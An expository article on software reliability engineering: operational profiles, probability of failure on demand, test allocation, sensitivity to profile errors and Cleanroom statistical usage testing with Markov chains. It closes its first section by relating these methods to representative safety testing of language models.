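# Operational profiles and statistical usage testing as a model for sampling AI deployment conditions

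## Why the frequency of use matters to a failure rate

Software reliability engineering studies how often programs fail in use. Its characteristic method is statistical testing, also called operational testing. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, define it as testing in which a random process generates test cases with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. The share of tests that fail is therefore an estimate of the share of uses that will fail. The two main forms are the operational profile, for which the engineer John Musa published a procedure in 1993, and the statistical usage testing of the Cleanroom method of software development. Both were meant to estimate how often a system will fail once people are using it, which developers of language models now need to know too.

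### One program, two users

Suppose a small program takes a date from 1800 onwards and returns the day of the week. Its author forgot that 1900 was not a leap year. The program therefore counts a 29 February 1900 that never happened and returns the wrong day for every date before March 1900.

The mistake in the code is a *fault*, a flaw in the system. A *failure* is an occasion when the system does not do what its users require. The fault has been in the program since the author wrote the line, but a failure happens only when somebody enters an old date. A *demand* is one use of the system that can succeed or fail, which in this program means entering a date and getting back a weekday. For a bank's software, a demand might be a transaction, and for a nuclear reactor's protection system, it is an emergency in which the system has to act.

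An *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a given output counts as a failure. A printed calendar would do for the date program. Sources disagree about what the oracle should check against. Strigini and Littlewood have it judge a test run against the software's specification. RIT's *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of teaching slides, counts it as a failure when users cannot get their work done, even if the specification permits what the software did. The two standards agree about weekdays but differ where the specification is vague or asks for the wrong thing.

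Suppose a payroll clerk and a genealogist use identical copies of the program. The clerk mostly enters recent dates and occasionally a colleague's date of birth, while the genealogist mostly enters dates from old parish registers.

| Date entered | Does the program fail? | Clerk's share of demands | Genealogist's share of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 1900 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.600 |
| March 1900 to 1999 | No | 0.100 | 0.350 |
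| 2000 or later | No | 0.899 | 0.050 |

Each of the two right-hand columns is an *operational profile*, which is the set of inputs and operating conditions a system encounters in use, with the probability of each. The clerk and the genealogist run the same code with the same fault, but the clerk gets a wrong weekday once in a thousand demands and the genealogist gets one six times in ten. These numbers are invented and extreme, but the effect occurs in practice. Strigini and Littlewood note that operating systems have dramatically different profiles from one user to the next, so users find them reliable to very different degrees.

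Even a single person can use some functions far more often than others. The RIT slides describe a word processor user who inserts text 1,000 times a session, opens a file once a session and upgrades the software once every six months. At five sessions a day, the user makes roughly 900,000 insertions for each upgrade. A fault that spoils one insertion in 10,000 would therefore cause about 90 failures between one upgrade and the next.

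### The probability of failure on demand

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the next demand drawn from the operational profile ends in failure. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, it is a weighted sum over the inputs:

$$\text{PFD} = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is input $x$, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The date program fails on either all dates of a given kind or none of them, so each row of the table can be treated as a single input. The sum is 0.001 × 1 + 0.100 × 0 + 0.899 × 0 = 0.001 for the clerk and 0.600 × 1 + 0.350 × 0 + 0.050 × 0 = 0.600 for the genealogist. The sums differ only because $P(x)$ differs between the two users, since $F(x)$ depends on the program and the oracle.

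Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses this formula to count only dangerous failures, a restriction he takes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The same sum works for any class of failure, provided that whoever makes the claim states which class it covers. The class matters because the formula gives every failure in it equal weight. A botched upgrade may take the user a day to fix, while a misplaced character takes a second. Where consequences differ this much, it makes sense to calculate a separate probability for each grade of severity.

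The date program's failures can be described with probabilities even though nothing in the program is random. If it fails today when given 4 July 1876, it will fail on the same input tomorrow. Strigini and Littlewood attribute the uncertainty to not knowing which inputs users will choose next and not knowing in advance which inputs the program fails on. The failures are systematic, meaning that the same circumstances always cause them, but when those circumstances will occur is a matter of chance.

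Some systems behave randomly. A language model usually picks its words by a random draw, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. For such systems, the only change to the formula is to replace the 0 or 1 with $f(x)$, the probability that the system fails when it receives $x$. Suppose a model replaces the date program and gets the weekday wrong 30% of the time for dates before March 1900, 2% of the time for dates from then to 1999 and 1% of the time for later ones. The clerk's probability of failure is then 0.001 × 0.30 + 0.100 × 0.02 + 0.899 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. The genealogist's is 0.600 × 0.30 + 0.350 × 0.02 + 0.050 × 0.01, or about 19%. The replacement is therefore worse than the old program for the clerk and much better for the genealogist.

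The figure is the probability of failure on one demand, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of demands. If the clerk enters 1,000 dates in the old program, and each is an independent draw from the profile, the chance of no failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For systems that run continuously, engineers usually prefer a rate per hour. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) lists requirements of both kinds, including one failure in 1,000 demands for the main protection system of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in Britain and one failure in a billion hours for the flight control of some airliners.

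### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

Strigini and Littlewood define the *size* of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen test case. The leap-year fault has size 0.001 for the clerk and 0.6 for the genealogist, so the size of a fault depends on the profile.

Ed Adams of IBM showed in 1984 that software faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. According to Zhao's summary, about a third of the faults observed in nine large IBM products each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Those years are added up across customers, so a fault of this kind in a product with 5,000 installations in constant use will cause a failure for one customer about once a year. Hatton (2001) reports in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that only about 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the failures.

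Accounts of the study differ on the share of faults that practically never caused a failure. Hatton also gives a third, and Strigini and Littlewood give "some 30%", but Littlewood's 2005 slides put the 5,000-year faults at more than 60%. The lower figure has more support, including from Littlewood's earlier manual. By either figure, a large part of the faults hardly ever caused a failure.

Repairing one frequent fault can help users more than repairing many rare ones. A fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years contributes 0.0002 failures a year. If their rates simply add, removing 100 such faults saves the average user 0.02 failures a year, or one failure every 50 years. A single fault that causes a failure every five years contributes 0.2 failures a year, so removing it prevents ten times as many failures as removing the other hundred. Zhao offers the comparison as an illustration,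 not a measurement. Real faults can overlap, so their rates may not add exactly, but the conclusion does not depend on an exact sum.

This is why large programs can be full of faults and still work tolerably well. Littlewood estimates that commercial software has around 30 faults per thousand lines of code, which would mean more than a million faults in the 35 million lines of Windows XP. Yet the average running time between failures of Windows rose from about 300 hours in the 95 and 98 versions to about 3,000 hours, even as the program grew larger and more complex and presumably gained faults.

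There is a further trouble with counting faults. Strigini and Littlewood argue that a program does not contain a definite number of them. Different engineers will repair the same failure in different ways, and one may need a series of fixes where a more perceptive colleague needs one. The first engineer has then "found more faults" and is plainly the worse of the two. A failure probability does not have this defect, because it depends on which inputs fail and how often they occur, and not on how anyone groups them. (How well sampling by use finds faults, compared with a deliberate search for them, is a separate matter.)

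### What the estimate takes for granted

Nobody can compute the sum directly for a program of substantial size, because that requires knowing the outcome for every input. Testers instead sample demands and count the failures. Drawing a conclusion about future use from that count depends on six premises.

1. The demand is defined. The testers have settled where one use begins and ends, what state the system starts from and what belongs to the input. Strigini and Littlewood want the input to cover everything that affects the output, which can include the load on the computer and data that another program left in its memory.

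2. The test sample follows the operational profile. If the supplier tests the genealogist's copy on the clerk's dates, the most careful test in the world will give 0.1% where the truth is 60%. Testers may sample unevenly on purpose, for instance to see more of the rare dates, if they know how far they have departed from the profile and correct for it in the calculation. This correction is *reweighting*, and it cannot make up for inputs that the testers never sampled.

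3. The outcomes are independent, or the analysis models their dependence. Suppose that 2,000 test demands come in 100 batches of 20, and that the demands in a batch always succeed or fail together. The testers then have 100 observations' worth of information, and an interval that they calculate from 2,000 will be much too narrow.

4. The oracle is accurate. Real oracles pass some failures and reject some correct outputs, and when failures are rare the wrongful rejections can swamp everything else. Take a true failure rate of 0.1% and an oracle that catches nine failures in ten but also rejects one correct output in a hundred. It will report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the truth, and more than nine in ten of the reported failures will be false alarms.

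5. The system stays the same. A new version, a new configuration or different hardware can each invalidate the result. Even a repair is a change: Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven is itself faulty.

6. Future use resembles the profile. Strigini and Littlewood are fairly confident of this for software that controls well-understood physical equipment, and much less so for business systems, because a new product prompts its users to do things with it that the designers never envisaged.

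If all six premises hold, the share of failures in the sample estimates the probability of failure on demand for that version of the system under that profile, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be by chance. With 20 failures in 2,000 independent demands, the estimate is 1%, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Applying the conclusion to other users or later versions requires further argument. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not help with most of the premises. If the profile is wrong or the oracle is biased, the interval narrows around the wrong number, which makes the result look more trustworthy without correcting the error.

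### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Most safety tests of language models deliberately use inputs that are not a representative sample of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual tests before release as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts, selected because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. This is *fault-seeking testing*, in which testers choose inputs that are likely to expose failures, whatever their frequency in use. It is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong, but the resulting percentages are not failure rates in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. For a benchmark built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly,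 it warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI's account of joint tests with its competitor Anthropic also cautions against treating results from deliberately difficult environments as a picture of misbehaviour in the real world. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail once in a hundred ordinary conversations or once in a million, depending on how often users write similar prompts and how often the model fails on other ones.

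## Building an operational profile

The clerk's and the genealogist's profiles used invented shares of old and recent dates. For a real product, someone has to determine these shares, often before the product has any users. Musa (1993), then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out a procedure for this in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. It builds five profiles, of customers, users, system modes, functions and operations, which lead from the people who buy the product to the tasks that the code carries out.

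### From customers to operations

Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, illustrates the method with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. A subscriber phones the service and enters the numbers where she can be reached at different times. Fone Follower forwards her calls and faxes to those numbers. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries her pager, if she has one, and then voice mail.

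The *customer profile* lists the types of customer, with the share of use that each accounts for. A customer is whoever acquires the product, which in this case means telephone companies that sell the service on to businesses and individuals. Marketing data and the business case for the product supply the shares. Suppose that city telephone companies account for 60% of use and rural ones for 40%. (These figures, and the ones in the next three paragraphs, are invented so as to arrive at a number that Musa gives.)

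The *user profile* does the same for the people who work with the system directly. Engineers group them by job role, including administrators and maintenance staff, who are easy to forget. The same type of user can appear under several types of customer, so engineers multiply its share of use within each customer type by that customer type's share of all use, then add the results. If business subscribers generate 70% of the use at city companies and 20% at rural ones, they generate 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 of all use. Households generate the other half, if we ignore the administrators.

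The *system-mode profile* divides use by the system's state, such as ordinary traffic, overload or maintenance. Each mode can have its own profile, because the mix of tasks differs between modes and the same call may take a different route through the code when the system is overloaded.

The last two profiles describe what the system does. The *functional profile* lists functions as users think of them, and engineers can write it from the requirements before any design exists. The *operational profile* lists operations, the tasks the finished system performs. "Forward a call" is one function, but Fone Follower carries it out through six operations, because faxes, voice calls to people with pagers and voice calls to people without them all need different processing. If fax calls make up 25% of operations for business subscribers and 5% for households, their overall share is 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50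 × 0.05 = 0.15.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014), part of Musa's later course material, simplifies the procedure to five steps. Engineers identify whoever or whatever starts operations, list the operations, have the list reviewed, estimate how often each operation occurs, and divide each rate by the total. The first step covers the earlier customer and user profiles but also includes other machines. This matters for Fone Follower because about 89% of its operations begin when the telephone network delivers a call.

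The material also gives rules of thumb for listing operations. Each operation should differ from every other by more than 100 lines of code, so that testing it has a good chance of exposing faults that the other tests miss. A typical product has between 20 and several hundred operations, and building the profile takes roughly half a staff hour per operation.

### Finding the rates

The best source for an operational profile is a record of how people used the previous release or a similar system. The *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (Daughtrey, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2013), a guide prepared for the US Department of Defense, cautions that engineers have to adjust the old rates for new features and new surroundings. They also have to watch for "filler" operations, which some systems run when otherwise idle, because a raw count from the logs could make these look like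 the system's main function.

A new product has no usage logs, but Musa argues in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that the data usually exist and engineers don't know about them. He says companies seldom approve a product without a business case, and to show a profit, its writers have to estimate how often customers will use each function. This is reasonable, but the estimates for new features may be optimistic because people write business cases to get products approved.

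Failing that, engineers ask people who know the field, including prospective users. One technique is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see what the others said and revise. Williams and Musa also allow engineers to assign equal probabilities to the operations they expect to be rare, or even to all operations, though doing so for all of them amounts to having no profile.

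A few simple shares can also produce a long table. Daughtrey and colleagues give a profile for an imaginary telephone billing system with twelve kinds of account. Nine of the twelve probabilities are exactly the products of three sets of shares: 80% of accounts are residential and 20% business; 75% have no calling plan, 20% have a national plan and 5% an international one; and 99% are paid up. The largest entry, for paid-up residential accounts without a plan, is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.594.

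Multiplying the shares this way is correct only if the characteristics are independent. If businesses with international plans paid late one time in ten, their overdue accounts would make up 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001 of the total, more than three times the 0.0003 in the table. This error is easy to miss because the product can be wrong even when each individual share is correct.

### Allocating 500 test cases

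Once each operation has a probability, dividing up the tests is simple arithmetic. The table applies the profile in Musa to 500 test cases. The last column adjusts the allocation as in Williams and Musa, so that every operation gets at least one test case and critical operations get extra ones.

| Operation | Probability | Probability × 500 | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 | 90 |
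| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 60 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Audit of part of the phone number database | 0.009 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 1 |
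| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 2 |

The adjustments bring the total to 504, and the testers can either run the extra four or trim the larger groups. (The 500 comes from the course version, which uses slightly different probabilities. There, fax calls have a share of 0.17 and get 85 cases.)

The testers first run each case by itself. They then run a load test, in which a program picks operations at random according to the profile and runs them together under conditions like those in the field. The same test case can come up many times. Musa uses the failures to estimate the *failure intensity*, the number of failures per hour or per million calls, and divides it by the developers' objective for that number. Early in Fone Follower's testing the ratio was close to 16. In principle the product is ready when the ratio reaches 1,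 but Musa waits for 0.5 to allow for error in the estimate. He also warns that the ratio can rise suddenly just because the testers have changed the mix of operations, as in the example of the clerk and the genealogist.

Two features of this scheme weaken the link between test results and real use. First, the profile stops at the level of the operation. Within an operation, testers in the StickyMinds article choose with equal probability among the kinds of input that the code treats differently, such as a fax call forwarded to a local number. Suppose there are three kinds, local, long-distance and international, and that international numbers make up 2% of real fax calls but a third of the tests. If one international fax in ten fails and the others never do, the tests will show a 3.3% failure rate for faxes, while users experience 0.2%.

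Williams and Musa calculate the number of test cases from the length of the program, the staff hours available and the budget, with little regard to statistics. If 500 independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million. The objective for Fone Follower's own software is 100 per million calls, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 independent calls without a failure. The load test can supply that many runs, but it draws them from the same 500 prepared cases. Repeating a case under different loads may reveal something new, though not as much as a fresh input would.

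### Rare operations with serious consequences

If tests are allocated in proportion to use, recovery from hardware failure gets almost none, because it occurs only once in a million operations. Yet if the recovery fails, the whole service may stay down. Williams and Musa call an operation critical if its success adds a great deal of value and its failure greatly affects human life, cost or the system's capabilities.

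Testers can give critical operations a separate profile and test them as if they were a separate product, which produces a separate estimate of their failures. The other option is to keep a single profile and raise the critical operations' share of the tests.

Musa's course material takes the second route, starting from the failure intensity objective. Customers will tolerate 200 failures per million calls from Fone Follower as a whole. The telephone network is expected to cause 95 of these, the operating system 4 and the hardware 1, which leaves 100 for the new software. The objective for recovery from hardware failure is much stricter, at 0.025 failures per million calls. The ratio of the two objectives, 100 / 0.025 = 4,000, is the *acceleration factor*. Multiplying the operation's ordinary allocation by this factor gives 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

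Two test cases are weak evidence, because a recovery procedure that failed one time in five would still pass both 64% of the time. Because the testers now run this operation far more often than users do, they also need to reweight its failures before including them in an estimate for the whole system.

The objectives themselves are supposed to reflect what a failure costs. RIT's slides reproduce a table of Musa's for this purpose:

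| Consequence of a failure | Objective, failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, or more than $1 billion | 0.000000001 | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 0.000001 | 114 years |
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 6 weeks |
| $100 | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| $10 | 0.1 | 10 hours |
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |

In every row, the cost multiplied by the failure rate comes to about a dollar an hour. The table therefore implies that the expected loss should be the same for every kind of failure. A company could reasonably choose a different sum, and many people would object to trading deaths against money at a fixed rate. Testing also can't practically establish the failure rate in the first row, since reaching 95% confidence would take around 340,000 years of operation without a failure.

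### Reported costs and benefits

Williams and Musa argue for the method with a small example. A system has two operations, one accounting for 90% of use and the other for 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours to find and fix them, at one fault per hour. If it splits the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on the first operation and one on the second, the weighted figure falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

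The example shows that it helps to know which operation people use more. It does not show that testing effort should be proportional to use, because testing only the first operation for all ten hours would have reduced the figure to 1.0. The example also assumes that every fault takes an hour to find and is equally likely to cause a failure whenever its operation runs, and Adams's data from IBM suggest otherwise.

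The StickyMinds article cites industry results from two releases of AT&T's International Definity PBX, a business telephone switching system. AT&T applied software reliability engineering, of which the operational profile is one part. Musa reports that customers' problem reports fell by a factor of ten, system testing time halved and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of installed systems ran for two years without a serious outage. He estimates that software reliability engineering initially takes no more than three staff days per person, and then costs between 0.1% and 3% of the project's budget. He also cites a 1997 survey in which Microsoft said that half of its software groups had adopted the practice and had seen benefits such as better test coverage.

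These reports come from practitioners and have no control groups. A product's second release differs from its first in many ways, including the team's experience, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from the operational profile. Teams with disappointing results also had less reason to publish, and Musa was not a neutral judge, since he taught courses and consulted on the method. It is easier to believe that the method takes little work, at half an hour per operation, than that it produced the reported benefits.

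### When the probabilities are wrong

The usual objection to operational profiles is that their probabilities are guesses, so the reliability estimate is a guess too. Musa replies in the StickyMinds article that a profile with errors is still far better than no profile. That is probably true for deciding how to allocate test time, but it is a weaker defence of the reliability estimate, because a wrong estimate can be worse than none if people rely on it.

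Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, took up the question of how far such errors affect the rate of failures in the field. The basic relationship follows from the formula for the probability of failure on demand. Divide the demands into usage classes, groups of demands treated as alike, such as Fone Follower's operations. Let $p_i$ be the true share of class $i$, $q_i$ the estimated share and $f_i$ the probability that a demand in the class fails. The error in the estimate is then

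$$\sum_i q_i f_i - \sum_i p_i f_i = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,f_i$$

The profile's shares and the true shares each add up to 1, so a profile that gives one class too much must give others too little. If all classes failed equally often, these errors would cancel, and even a very inaccurate profile would give the right overall failure probability. If failure rates differ between classes, the error in that probability is at most the share of use that the profile puts in the wrong classes, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure probabilities.

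Moderate errors in an operational profile often have little effect on the estimated failure rate. Suppose that fax calls fail three times in 10,000 and everything else fails once in 10,000. If fax calls make up 15% of use, the overall rate is 1.30 failures in 10,000. An engineer who estimated the fax share at 10%, a third too low, would get 1.20, which is only about 8% too low.

The tolerance disappears when most of the failures come from a class whose share is badly estimated. Suppose instead that adding a subscriber fails one time in ten and everything else fails once in 100,000. With the published share of 0.0005 for adding subscribers, the system fails about 60 times per million operations. If the true share is 0.005, which is quite possible when a new service is signing people up, it fails about 510 times per million. An error in the profile of less than half a percentage point of all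 use makes the true failure rate more than eight times the estimate. The estimated rate would meet an objective of 100 failures per million operations, but the true rate is about five times that objective.

The calculation also assumes that the failure probabilities stay the same when the profile changes. In practice they depend on the profile, because testers repair the faults they find. An operation with a mistakenly low share gets few tests, so its faults survive, and users then run it more often than planned. The largest errors in the profile therefore tend to coincide with high failure rates, where they do the most damage. In the example above, adding a subscriber gets one of the 504 test cases, and that case would pass nine times in ten.

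*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system whose developers used an operational profile to drive the tests. When outside customers tried the system in a beta test, its measured reliability differed from what the developers had expected. The developers attributed this to a difference in the operational profile and changed their system tests. Their explanation came after the fact and doesn't prove that the profile was the cause, but the change shows that they thought profile errors mattered.

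A developer who is unsure of the shares can work out how much the uncertainty matters. *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) gives a quick method that uses a Markov chain (a model of the system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them). For a simple profile, the developer can just repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible share for each class. In the fax example, shares between 10% and 20% give rates from 1.2 to 1.4 failures in 10,000, so a single figure is adequate. For adding subscribers, shares from 0.0005 to 0.005 give rates from 6 to 51 failures in 100,000, so the developer would do better to find out how many people are signing up than to run more tests.

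## Statistical usage testing in the Cleanroom method

A company can add Musa's operational profile to its existing way of developing software. At IBM's Federal Systems Division, the mathematician Harlan Mills and his colleagues instead built an entire development method around random tests drawn from expected use. They called it Cleanroom, after the rooms where manufacturers make microchips. Dyer and Mills (1981) explain in *Cleanroom Software Development* that the main aim is to keep defects out of the software during development, so that few remain to be removed afterwards.

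### Three teams

*Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) divides the work among three teams. Specification engineers write a formal description of what the software must do and the statistics of its expected use, and they divide the product into increments. Development engineers write each increment and check it by reasoning, but never run it. Certification engineers then run it on inputs drawn at random from the expected use. In the three early projects that *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes, a typical increment had 5,000 to 15,000 lines of code.

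The developers treat a program as a rule for a mathematical function, which gives one result for every possible starting point. They state what each piece of code should compute and then argue, in group inspections, that its steps, branches and loops do so. For the date program, they would have to show that the leap-year rule is right for every year from 1800 onwards, which would force them to consider 1900, a case that a few test runs on recent dates would miss.

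People also make mistakes in this kind of reasoning, but according to Mills and his colleagues, the faults that remain are mostly simple. In one early project, developers corrected them in about a fifth of the time they needed for faults left over from ordinary debugging.

The certification team measures reliability and leaves the repairs to the developers. Selby, Basili and Baker (1986), in *Cleanroom software development*, stress that the team's job is not to help the developers bring the product up to an acceptable standard. If testers started hunting for faults, their sample would no longer reflect how the software is used. Like Musa, Mills makes an exception to sampling by use for rare but critical inputs, which the test plan can include with probability 1.

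### The certification model

For a finished product, testers can estimate the mean time to failure by averaging the times between failures. In Cleanroom, however, every correction produces a new version, which may run for only a short while before the next correction replaces it. No single version gets enough testing for a good estimate of its own. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, therefore derived a model that pools the results from successive versions:

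$$\text{MTTF}_c = M R^c$$

Here $M$ is the mean time to failure of the first version, $c$ is the number of corrections so far, and $R$ is the factor by which each correction lengthens the mean time to failure. If $M$ is 10 hours and $R$ is 1.5, the mean time to failure after ten corrections is about 577 hours. The logarithm of the formula is $\log M + c \log R$, a straight line in $c$. *Cleanroom certification model* (Currit, 1983) proposes estimating the parameters by least squares from the times recorded during testing, and compares this with the more common method of maximum likelihood.

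The model assumes that the tests follow expected use and that every correction multiplies the mean time to failure by the same factor. The second assumption holds exactly in one idealised case. Suppose a program has a long series of faults, each causing failures two-thirds as often as the one before, and the developers remove them in order of frequency without making mistakes. Each correction then leaves two-thirds of the previous failure rate, so the mean time to failure grows by a factor of 1.5. The very wide spread of failure rates in Adams's IBM data makes something like this plausible. But if a program had ten faults that caused failures equally often, the first correction would lengthen the mean time to failure by 11% and the ninth would double it.

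Errors in $R$ also compound. If the true factor in the example is 1.4, ten corrections give 289 hours, half of what the supplier promised. The final version, with its promised 577 hours, may have run for only a day or two. To demonstrate that figure with 95% confidence and without a growth model, the testers would need to run that version for about 1,700 hours without a failure.

Mills and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know that the parameters are correct, so they describe the model and its estimators as a "contractual basis" on which supplier and customer agree. By 1993 Mills was describing a stricter rule, under which any failure cancels the certificate and the testers start again after the repair, ignoring all earlier results. This rule removes the assumption about reliability growth but requires much more testing.

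### Usage as a Markov chain

The certification team needs a description of use from which it can draw tests at random. *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) describes use as a Markov chain, with a state for each situation that affects what the user is likely to do next. A list of operations and their shares of use is not enough for an interactive program, because what people do next depends on what they have just done.

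Their example is a menu with five items: select a project, enter data, analyse data, print a report and exit. The user moves the cursor with the arrow keys and presses Enter to choose. Until the user has selected a project, pressing Enter on any of the three middle items does nothing. To know what a key will do, a tester has to know where the cursor is and whether a project has been selected. Five cursor positions, each with or without a project, give ten states. Whittaker and Thomason add states for the other screens and for the program before it starts and after it ends.

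Testers take the probabilities from records of an earlier version or a prototype, as with Musa's profiles. If they have neither, they give every move out of a state the same probability, which Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, call the mathematically neutral choice.

Testers then use a random number generator to choose a path through the chain from start to finish, and the inputs along the path form one test case. They can also calculate statistics about the test cases before running them. In the menu example, a test case has 20.1 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The least likely move takes an average of 36 test cases to appear, or about an hour of testing at five seconds per input.

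The chain also gives the long-run share of each state, which is the fraction of all steps that users spend there. Musa's engineers estimate such shares directly. With a chain, engineers estimate the probability of each move and calculate the shares from those probabilities, which gives them a way to check the model. Poore and Trammell insist that the model has to change if people who know the product find the calculated shares absurd.

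### A small chain worked through

Suppose that users of an information service ask a first question and then either ask a follow-up or leave:

| Current state | Probability of a follow-up next | Probability of exit next |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Follow-up | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let $E_F$ be the expected number of questions from a follow-up onwards, including that follow-up. There is one for certain, and with probability 0.5 the user is back in the same position:

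$$E_F = 1 + 0.5\,E_F, \quad\text{so}\quad E_F = 2$$

A session that starts with a first question therefore has an expected length of

$$E_Q = 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.2$$

questions, or turns. For exactly one follow-up, the user has to ask it and then leave, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance of no follow-up is 0.4, so the chance of two or more is also 0.3.

An average session has one first question and 1.2 follow-ups, so in the long run follow-ups make up 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%, of all questions. A test set of only first questions would leave out more than half of what users ask, even though 40% of sessions end after the first question.

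### Recording the tests in a second chain

Whittaker and Thomason use a second chain to record what happens during testing. This *testing chain* starts with the same states as the usage chain and a count of zero for each move between them. The testers add one to a count whenever a test makes that move. If the software fails, they insert a new state for the failure at that point in the sequence. Dividing the counts by their totals turns them into probabilities. After a repair, the testers reset the counts if they want the chain to describe the current version.

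If 100 test sessions of the information service match the usage chain exactly, 60 of the first questions lead to a follow-up. There are 120 follow-ups altogether, of which 60 lead to another follow-up and 60 to an exit. If the service fails just before the user leaves on one of those exits, the testing chain's probability of moving from a follow-up to an exit drops from 60/120 to 59/120, and the probability of moving to the failure state becomes 1/120. From this chain, the testers can calculate that a session has a 99% chance of ending without a failure, as well as the average number of steps between failures.

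The difference between the two chains tells them how closely the tests have followed the usage model:

$$D(U,T) = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in the usage chain $U$, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the corresponding probability in the testing chain $T$, and $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of state $i$ in the usage chain. $D$ is zero when the chains match, and it is undefined until the tests have made every possible move at least once.

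In the example, only the move from a follow-up to an exit differs between the chains. If exit counts as a state, the long-run share of follow-ups is 1.2 / 3.2 = 0.375, and $D$ is 0.375 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4917), or about 0.0045. If the testers continue to 1,000 sessions in the same proportions without another failure, $D$ falls to about 0.00045. Whittaker and Thomason would stop testing once $D$ is below a preset threshold and has changed little for a long time. Each failure raises $D$, so the testers must run more failure-free sessions to lower it again.

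A small $D$ is good evidence that the tests were a fair sample of the modelled use, but weaker evidence that the software works. Suppose that 1% of follow-ups always fail. As testing continues, $D$ will settle at about 0.0054. Testers using a threshold of 0.01 would stop and release a service that fails in about 1.2% of sessions, so they need a separate target for the failure rate. Whittaker and Thomason offer the analysis as a supplement to reliability models.

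### Results from Cleanroom projects

The first Cleanroom product was IBM's COBOL Structuring Facility, a program that rewrites unstructured COBOL code in a structured form. Its second version had 52,000 new or changed lines, and Mills reports that certification led to 179 corrections, or about 3.4 per thousand of those lines. By his account, ordinary programmers leave about 50 defects per thousand lines before debugging and up to five afterwards. The Cleanroom developers, who did not run the program, had thus matched the usual result of debugging.

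Mills also reports on a NASA system of about 30,000 lines for determining a spacecraft's orientation. Compared with similar systems, it had one-fifth the failure rate, and productivity was 70% higher. The early analysis by Green, Kouchakdjian and Basili, in *The cleanroom case study in the Software Engineering Laboratory*, is more cautious, finding evidence of lower failure rates and a possible gain in productivity. According to Prowell, Trammell and colleagues (1999), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, the laboratory went on to develop four systems of increasing size with Cleanroom and saw consistent improvements. They add that IBM sold thousands of a storage adapter containing Cleanroom code, and that no field failures had been reported in that code when IBM retired the adapter in 1997.

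In one early project, developers verified some parts of the product by reasoning and debugged others. Mills and his colleagues report that the verified parts provided about half of the functions but accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures. This comparison within one product is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies, though the verified parts may have been easier to write.

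Most of these figures come from people who invented, taught or sold the method. The figures also describe Cleanroom as a whole, which includes precise specifications, trained staff, group inspections and independent testers as well as random tests drawn from use. Any of these could account for the improvement.

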